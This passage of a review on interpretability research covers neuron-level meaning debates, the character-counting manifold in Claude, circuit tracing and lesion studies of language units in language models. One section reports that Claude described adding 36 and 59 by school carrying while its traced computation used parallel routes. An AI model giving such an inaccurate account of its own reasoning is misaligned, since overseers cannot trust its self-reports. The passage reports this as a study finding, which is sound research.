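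Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, where a larger version had neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, we would expect the smaller networks to mix unrelated things more. The improved network differs from the original, so its clean neurons don't prove that 4e:55 was clean. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture too and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they came to cover reasonable, related concepts.

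For language models, he gives preliminary figures from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Units in many current language models can have positive or negative activations, and a "neuron pole" is one of these two sides. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

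### The objections

Some readers treated the essay as a historic breakthrough. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important work but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% figure, from 2023, was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata rechecked a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with modern tools and judged that about 70% have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points. But the 2023 project also used a different standard. It scored a written description of a neuron by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, and a neuron can have one main meaning without passing that test.

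According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on whether weak activations are included. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people related to him.

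How researchers treat weak activations matters because superposition would often show up there. In the pentagon example, a neuron aligned with "apple" has an activation of 1 for apple and 0.31 for each neighbouring concept, so a researcher who looked only at activations above 0.5 would think it responded only to apple. People can also easily find something in common between almost any two things after the fact. Some of Cammarata's explanations are easier to check than the V shape. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparent gibberish in web addresses. The gibberish was encoded text, and when he decoded it, he found "pr" words.

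*Media Monitor* (2026) reports two broader objections in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata responded that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

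Potts's description fits the V shape better than it fits the retraining experiments, which other laboratories can repeat. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because naming each neuron's main job is different from explaining what the neurons compute together. Nanda has a similar worry. In Hindustan Times' example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion possible pairs, and describing each neuron separately would cover none of those pairs.

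### What would decide the right unit

Leavitt and Morcos offer a way to study this dispute experimentally. They argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and ask for hypotheses that a result could prove wrong. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" is too vague to test. "The network contains feature-selective neurons" is testable, but confirming it would reveal little about whether the network depends on them. Most of Cammarata's percentages support this second kind of claim.

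Their stronger version makes two competing predictions. If the network relies on single neurons, then silencing a neuron selective for curves should make it worse at recognizing round objects, and the damage should be greater for more selective neurons. If it relies on directions spread across several neurons, then removing the "curve" direction should do more damage than silencing single neurons. To remove a direction d of length 1, an experimenter subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

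new state = state − (reading of d) × d.

In the earlier example, "French" lies along (0.8, 0.6), and the state (4, 3) gives a reading of 5. Silencing the first unit leaves (0, 3), which still gives a reading of 1.8. Removing the "French" direction from the original state brings the reading to 0.

The same approach could test the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. If it detects V shapes, it should respond to them in drawings that contain no fur, eyes or metal, and its response should fall as the angle widens, giving it a tuning curve. Silencing it should also affect the recognition of all kinds of V-shaped objects. If superposition is right, there should be a "car" direction whose removal harms the recognition of cars but not cats, and silencing 4e:55 should harm car recognition less than removing that direction does. The experimenter would need to choose the direction with one set of images, test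 it on another, and compare it with random directions. There are far more directions than neurons, so an unrestricted search would probably find, by chance, one whose removal did more damage than silencing the neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos point out a further limit of lesions, which show what happens when a network loses a neuron it was trained with, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response varies between classes such as "cat" and "car". The networks did about as well without this selectivity, and sometimes better. This weakens the case for grandmother cells, but it is less of a problem for Cammarata, because a V-shape neuron responds to several classes and would score low on class selectivity however sharply it was tuned to the shape.

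Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models, concentrating on neurons in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) compares circuits built from these neurons with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. The neuron circuits reproduced the model's behaviour equally well with no more components, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether written descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. It also looks for the activations that are critical to the model, which is a more principled way to decide how many of the weak activations matter. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so independent replication would be valuable.

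*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

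The answer may also differ between parts of the same network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could study single neurons in the MLP layers but would still need directions to interpret the residual stream.

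Even readable neurons often work in groups. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A whole population of neurons may represent some quantities as positions along a curve, with no single neuron or direction for each quantity.

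## Activity across many neurons: how a language model counts the characters in a line

Researchers can also study what many neurons do together without assigning a meaning to each one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Elman did this in 1991 with a small network that read sentences word by word. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to follow the activity of many units in a few dimensions. In 2015, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found individual neurons that tracked the length of a line of text.

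In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied line length in a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They found that the model represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve. Mathematicians call such a curve or curved surface a manifold.

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed maximum line width. A person can see the margin, but a language model receives only tokens, with no labels giving their lengths. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters since the last break, work out the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

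In the study's main example, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space before it. The line would reach 51, so the model should predict a line break. In another version, the next word is "tin", which fits because it would bring the line to only 46.

### Counting along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in a varied collection of prose with new ones, at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Despite the probe's accuracy, the count does not lie along a single straight direction.

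To find the shape of the model's representation of the character count, researchers averaged the residual stream in layer 2 over all tokens at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components.

They tested whether the model used this curve in two ways. First, they removed the curve's subspace from an early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Second, they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" example:

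new state = old state − average state at 42 characters + average state at the chosen count.

The researchers made this change in three adjacent early layers and made a matching change at the previous token. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model predicted a line break.

To represent 150 counts along a straight line, the model would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own dimension would use far too many dimensions. A curve through a few dimensions can help with both problems. Suppose a network places the counts from 0 to 100 around a circle, 3 degrees apart. The similarity of two counts is then the cosine of the angle between them. The network can also add a second circle, in two further dimensions, with the counts 12 degrees apart.

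| Difference between two counts | Similarity on the first circle | Average similarity on both circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second circle makes it easier to distinguish neighbouring counts, but counts 30 apart become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of ripple in Claude. A probe for one count responded most at that count, less at nearby counts, and slightly more again at counts further away.

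Several attention heads build the curve together. No single head gives an accurate count, but the sum of their outputs does. Five heads in layer 0 give a count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers give 0.97. One of these heads attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens, and during that time its output supports counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the break, its default estimate is 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

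### Comparing the count with the line width

At the line-break token, the model represents the width of the previous line along a similar curve. It then has to compare that width with the current line's character count. An attention head compares a vector from the current token, called the query, with a vector from each earlier token, called the key. The better they match, the more information the head brings in from that earlier token.

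Gurnee and colleagues use the term "boundary head" for a head that rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. Suppose a head rotates the count forward by 15 degrees, or five characters, on the first circle above. For a width of 50, the match is 0 at a count of 15, 0.5 at 25 and 1 at 45. For a width of 80, the match is strongest at a count of 75. The same rotation therefore detects the approaching edge at any width. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising past the edge instead of peaking just before it.

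In Claude, the directions for count and width have a similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the boundary head transforms them, the best matches reach almost 1. A single boundary head isn't enough, since one gives similar outputs with five and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes the whole range.

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight line can separate the words that fit from those that don't. If we plot the remaining space on one axis and the word's length on the other, "aluminum" is at (8, 9), which doesn't fit, and "tin" is at (8, 4), which does. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91.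 If we pick at random one place where a line break belongs and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly about 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model hasn't yet predicted the right next word.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to design an illusion. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a break. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. With most pairs, a break remained the most likely token, but a few pairs, mostly related to code, strongly disrupted the prediction. This is the kind of test Lindsay recommended, in which researchers use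 a hypothesis about the inside of a network to predict a new result.

### Place cells and boundary cells

Before studying the curve, Gurnee and colleagues had found ten features that respond to the character count. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each is active over part of the line, for example from 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. On a straight track, each place cell covers one stretch, and together they cover the whole track. The features cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as animals and people judge large numbers less precisely than small ones.

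The features for the remaining space resemble boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. Again, each feature responds most strongly at its own particular distance.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that these analogies are imperfect. An electrode can record from a place cell, whereas a counting feature is a direction that a second network learned. The model also computes its position from the tokens since the last line break, not by moving through space. The resemblance is mainly in the tuning curves, and Jonas and Kording's study of a chip showed how little tuning curves can reveal about a mechanism. The interventions are much better evidence that the model uses the count.

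### One computation, two descriptions

The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. Two or three features are active at most counts, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the 150 average states from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the division into features isn't arbitrary. But some features also depend on the line width.

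The rest of the computation can also be described in two ways. In terms of features, "the current line has 35–50 characters" and "the previous line had 40–60 characters" together activate a feature for the approaching edge. That feature and one for saying "aluminum" activate another, which makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. In terms of geometry, an attention head rotates one curve to match another, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

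The geometric description is simpler because one rotation replaces many connections between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of stopping at the features a "complexity tax". But they made little progress when they first tried to understand the model with only probes and interventions. They hadn't realized that the count and the width were separate quantities, or that the model represented the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for by studying the features. It would be harder to find a curve for something less measurable than a character count.

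This case also shows a limit of studying individual neurons. Attention heads contributed four times as much to the character count as the MLP layers, so an audit like Cammarata's, applied to the MLP neurons, would miss most of the counting.

### How circuit tracing works

Researchers first found the features through circuit tracing, a method for identifying the steps behind one particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which has four stages.

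First, researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP layers to reproduce their outputs. The substitute's units are called features, and only a few are active at a time. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. In a smaller, 18-layer model, even the best substitute matched the original's next token on only half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases.

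Second, for the prompt under study, they add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, and they keep each attention head attending to the same tokens as in the original. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Third, they draw a graph of how the active features influence one another:

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B.

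If A has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, A adds 1 to B's input. A short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so a program removes the ones that have little effect on the output. Researchers then group the remaining features by meaning.

Finally, researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

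### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how a language model adds 36 and 59 and found two main routes that work in parallel. One route estimates the size of the answer by combining features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. The other route finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

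The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorized table. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active outside arithmetic problems, when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for its answer contained the same two parallel routes as before.

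Interventions support the graph over Claude's account. Suppressing the features for the last digits left the route that estimates the sum's size mostly intact. If the model carried a 1, the tens would depend on the result for the ones, so the suppression should have disturbed the rest of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 produced the answer 98, which looks as if the model had added 9 to 9. But Ameisen and colleagues warn against relying too much on the exact digits, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

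Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through weight adjustments that don't depend on any explanation. In this case, the model's explanation was poor evidence of how it added the numbers.

### How much does a traced graph explain?

Lindsey and colleagues largely agree with the common objection that researchers trace only part of the computation, and on prompts of their choosing. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even those examples leave out most of what the model does. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes it accounts for. On one acronym prompt in the 18-layer model, a graph with 236 nodes scored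 0.87, and a more readable graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

Treating attention as fixed is a particularly serious omission. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter B from the prompt, but not why it chose that option. The corrections are another gap because they have no inputs in the graph, so a researcher cannot trace them further back. In a request for malware disguised by odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were corrections, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

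The steps in an incomplete graph can still be correct, and researchers can check them by intervening on the original model. The swap from Texas to California would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorized that "Austin" follows "Dallas". Researchers can also fill some gaps in a graph by hand. In the line-break study, the crucial comparison took place in attention heads, so Gurnee and colleagues examined those heads directly.

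But the interventions are fairly crude. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest, which favours their hypothesis. The substitute's predictions about the effects of a change also get worse over successive layers. The method is therefore much better at showing that a mechanism exists than at showing that one is absent, and Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no dangerous reasoning in a model should only slightly reduce concern about it.

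### When a low-dimensional summary fails

The *Trading places* essay warned that a summary in a few dimensions may describe familiar data well but fail on new data. For example, suppose a network has two units, and its state after n characters is (n, 0) up to n = 50 and (50, n − 50) beyond that. A researcher who records only lines of up to 50 characters will find that one dimension explains all the variance. At 80 characters the state is (50, 30), but the summary leaves out the second unit and gives a count of 50.

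The line-break study has a similar weakness. Its six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among averages, which omit most of the differences between individual texts and only cover counts up to 150 characters. The linear probe is also a reason for caution, because it predicted the count almost perfectly but still suggested the wrong shape.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, with lines of up to 300 characters. They also describe the model's character count as a helix, but note that models' internal states often fall short of the ideal shapes in such descriptions. Attempts to reproduce the result in open models also suggest caution about generalizing from Claude. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks, and HarmlessAI's *Reproduction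 of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reports a result contrary to Anthropic's.

The geometry can still matter when the fit is imperfect. Todd and colleagues trained Llama to bring its internal states closer to the ideal helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

Todd and colleagues also tested Llama on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama represents the numbers in these questions partly as positions on circles. The original model answered 36.3% correctly. Training it only to improve the circles raised this to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training. But when the researchers copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the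 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. The training had therefore also changed other activity that the model needed, which a researcher looking only at the circles would have missed.

Researchers can test a summary on unfamiliar data. They can also change only the activity it describes and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The curve in Claude passed this second test in the "aluminum" example, but at 42 characters, that example is well within the range used to find the curve.

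## Localizing and lesioning: the language units of language models

A broad ability such as language is harder to look for inside a model than the number of characters in a line. Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a functional localizer. They scan people reading sentences or strings of made-up words, and pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. Most of these areas are in the left hemisphere. People with damage confined to them have severe trouble with language, but can still largely do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people think.

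In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same stimuli to look for language units in language models, then silenced the units they found.

### Finding and silencing the language units

They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, this gives 131,072 units. For each unit they computed a t value:

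t = (average for sentences − average for non-words) / standard error of the difference.

A unit that averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, has a t value of about 5.5. A unit that averages 20 and 15, with a standard deviation of 20, has a t value of 2.7, although the difference between its averages is ten times as large. The units with the highest t values count as the model's language units.

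AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models by setting their activations to zero. As a control, they silenced the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, and repeated this three times for each model. They used two tests of grammar, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and a broader test of language understanding, GLUE. The following figures are averages of their published scores over the ten models and three tests.

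| Share of units silenced | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Silencing 1% of Llama-2-13B's units, all of them language units, lowered its score on BLiMP from 84.8 to 51.4. In BLiMP, a model chooses between two sentences, so guessing would score 50. With its language units silenced, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but with random units silenced it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". Some models were much more fragile than others. Silencing 46 language units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points, while silencing 163 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than two.

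AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two other localizers from brain research. To find reasoning units, they compared hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. Both sets of stories involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories involve what a person thinks.

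AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. In Phi-3.5-mini, silencing the 1% of units chosen for reasoning lowered the score on a mathematics test from 40.3 to 32.1, while silencing random units resulted in a score of 41.6. But in Qwen2.5-3B, silencing the reasoning units lowered the score by 9.0 points, and silencing random units lowered it by 9.4. Falcon-7B scored 24.8 before any lesion, about what guessing among four answers would give, so the test could not measure a loss of ability.

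### Single and double dissociations

A lesion study has to show more than that damage makes a network worse. Suppose a researcher makes two different lesions in a network and measures its scores on two tasks (the numbers are invented):

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 80 |
| Lesion A | 55 | 78 |
| Lesion B | 88 | 45 |

Lesion A alone gives a single dissociation, meaning that it impairs one ability and spares the other. This could happen even if both tasks use the same units, with grammar needing 90% of them and arithmetic only 60%. Silencing any 20% of them would then harm grammar and spare arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that A removed units specific to grammar.

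Lesion B rules out the explanation that grammar is simply more fragile than arithmetic, because it harmed arithmetic and left grammar almost intact. Together, the two lesions make a double dissociation, which is stronger evidence than either lesion alone. It still doesn't show what the silenced units do. In the microprocessor, transistors whose loss stopped only one game carried out operations that any program could use.

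The language lesions don't demonstrate a double dissociation. The random control shows that the choice of units matters, but not that the damage is limited to language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails every task presented in words. An article from EPFL, AlKhamissi's university, compares the lesioned models to stroke patients who lose language while everything else remains intact, but the experiment supports only the loss of language. To test whether other abilities survive, AlKhamissi has suggested lesioning a model that also accepts images and seeing whether it can still identify objects.

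### Language units or merely large ones?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) offer a simpler explanation for the damage. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can be disastrous for the model. If the localizer picked out some of these outliers, silencing them would ruin the model's language whether or not they had a special role in language.

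Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer is prone to select such units because their activations are so large. This part of the argument is weaker for a localizer that uses t values, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change its t value. But an outlier could still have a high t value, and the random control would rarely reveal the problem. If a model had five critical units, a random 1% of its units would include none of them about 95% of the time. Gemma-2B lost less than one point when AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced a random 0.5% of its units, but more than nine when they silenced a random 1%. We would expect this if one of the larger samples included a critical unit, but we can't confirm it from the averages.

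Setting a unit to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the unit's activation with its value for a different input.

Hanna and colleagues also point out that a lesion shows only that units are necessary, not that they are sufficient. They therefore looked for circuits that could perform a task when everything outside them received activations from a different input. They measured a circuit's success as follows:

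faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully corrupted score) / (intact score − fully corrupted score).

If the intact model scores 0.90, the corrupted model 0.10 and the circuit 0.78, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.78 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.85, the minimum they required. They found circuits in five models for five tasks about the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and five about its use, such as recalling a capital city.

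The overlap between two tasks' circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either one. The median overlap was 0.15 for two tasks about form and 0.11 for a task about form and a task about use. A single language network should have produced a much larger difference. However, circuits for one task about form performed other tasks about form better than tasks about use. Different connections may therefore carry out similar computations, which a count of shared connections would miss.

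### Replications and failures

The strongest evidence of separate systems comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks from four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimated the importance of every neuron in the MLP layers from the two versions:

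importance ≈ change in activation between the versions × effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer.

They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other version of the problem, and tested the model on the remaining tasks.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
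| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The pattern amounts to a double dissociation among four domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values also produced it, so it doesn't depend on one kind of lesion. Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could have produced the pattern without any shared reasoning. But in GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words and yet can't solve the reasoning tasks, only language separated from the other domains.

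Han and colleagues found that models with altered language neurons made grammatical errors but could largely still reason, whereas the models in AlKhamissi's study could do nothing verbal. The difference probably comes from how the two studies chose neurons. Han's method compares similar questions, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gives a neuron that is equally active for both an importance of zero, even if the model needs it to read them. The method finds neurons that help decide between two answers, but would miss many of those needed to understand the question. Even within a domain, two tasks shared on average only 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% across domains.

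Narrower localizers have also worked. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) localized units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that these units causally support the models' performance on grammar. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) localized neurons in Llama-3 for different parts of speech. Silencing the verb neurons changed the part of speech the model produced in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% when random neurons were silenced. For noun neurons, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

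The localizers for reasoning and theory of mind did worse in a larger study. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested them on 11 language models and five models that also process images. Silencing the most active 1% of units did not harm performance significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, silencing the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory of mind tests, silencing the arithmetic localizer's units did more harm than silencing the theory of mind localizer's units, which is the opposite of a dissociation. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimuli were too narrow, since ten stories and some additions and subtractions cover little of what either ability involves.

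The way researchers score the importance of units can also affect the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an attempt to separate Chinese from English in 17 models. Silencing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model. But in 12 models, silencing the English neurons had no clear selective effect on English, which leaves only a single dissociation. A statistical test that added the two effects was still positive in all 17 models, but a strong effect for one language can make the sum positive without a double dissociation. Under a different measure of importance, the imbalance between the two languages reversed.

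### Mapping many functions at once

A localizer can find only what its contrast was designed to find. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups sparse autoencoder features by how they respond across many tasks. The researchers call the groups "parcels", after the areas on a map of the brain. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which gave the best combination of coherent groups, accurate descriptions and little duplication. One parcel, for example, responds to contradictions between two statements. Most of the analyses used Gemma2-2B, but the researchers found partly similar parcels in two other models.

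Sun and colleagues then linked the parcels to broader capabilities. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels. However, they had established these links using activity, meaning and the effects of interventions, so the test is partly circular unless they used separate examples for the two steps. They also report that hallucination and sycophancy disturb different systems in the model, which could help developers detect these failures.

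### Backup units and the number of lesions

As in brains, redundancy can hide an important unit from a lesion study. Suppose a network answers correctly whenever unit A or unit B is working. Silencing just one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Only silencing both reveals their role. The estimate that Han and colleagues used can have the same problem, because a small change in A may have no effect on the answer while B is working.

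A researcher would have to test every subset of units to be sure of finding every such combination. A network of n units has 2ⁿ subsets, including the intact network. For 20 units, that is 1,048,576 subsets, which would take 12 days to test at one lesion per second. Forty units would take about 35,000 years. Testing only pairs of units in Llama-3-8B would still require 8.6 billion lesions.

A more efficient search might avoid most of this work, but there are formal limits on how much it can help. In a 2025 paper cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. This means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Some versions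 remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough, though some more modest questions about circuits have efficient solutions.

Researchers therefore use shortcuts, and different shortcuts can give different answers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that one behaviour can have several circuit descriptions, depending on the method of analysis. Backup units are one possible reason, since a search could find either a unit or its backup and still describe a working circuit.

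### Finding a fact and editing it

Even an accurate localization may not show where to intervene. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a GPT model stores facts. The method adds noise to the model's representation of a name, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer outputs the building's city. It then restores the original activations at one place at a time and checks whether the answer returns. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and the researchers could change facts by editing weights there.

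In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not identify the best layer to edit. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had shown little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did.

The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose layer 5 adds 2 to the score for "Seattle" and layer 9 adds nothing. If an edit makes layer 9 add 3 to the score for "Boston", the model will answer "Boston", although layer 5 still contributes the old fact. Tracing finds where information passes through the model, but an edit can work at any place from which it can override the answer, so a repair has to be tested directly.

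### Graded lesions and converging methods

Better experiments can answer some of these objections to lesion studies, for example by varying the severity of the damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) zeroed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one component at a time, in five models of about a billion parameters each. If a component supports an ability, that ability should generally decline as the damage increases. A model that collapses completely at the lowest level of damage gives little information about any particular ability.

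Better controls also help. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spreads each lesion proportionally across a model's layers and components, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. It also compares the targeted lesion with a random one to show whether the loss depends on which weights are removed or only on how many, though a random lesion can still miss a few outlier weights.

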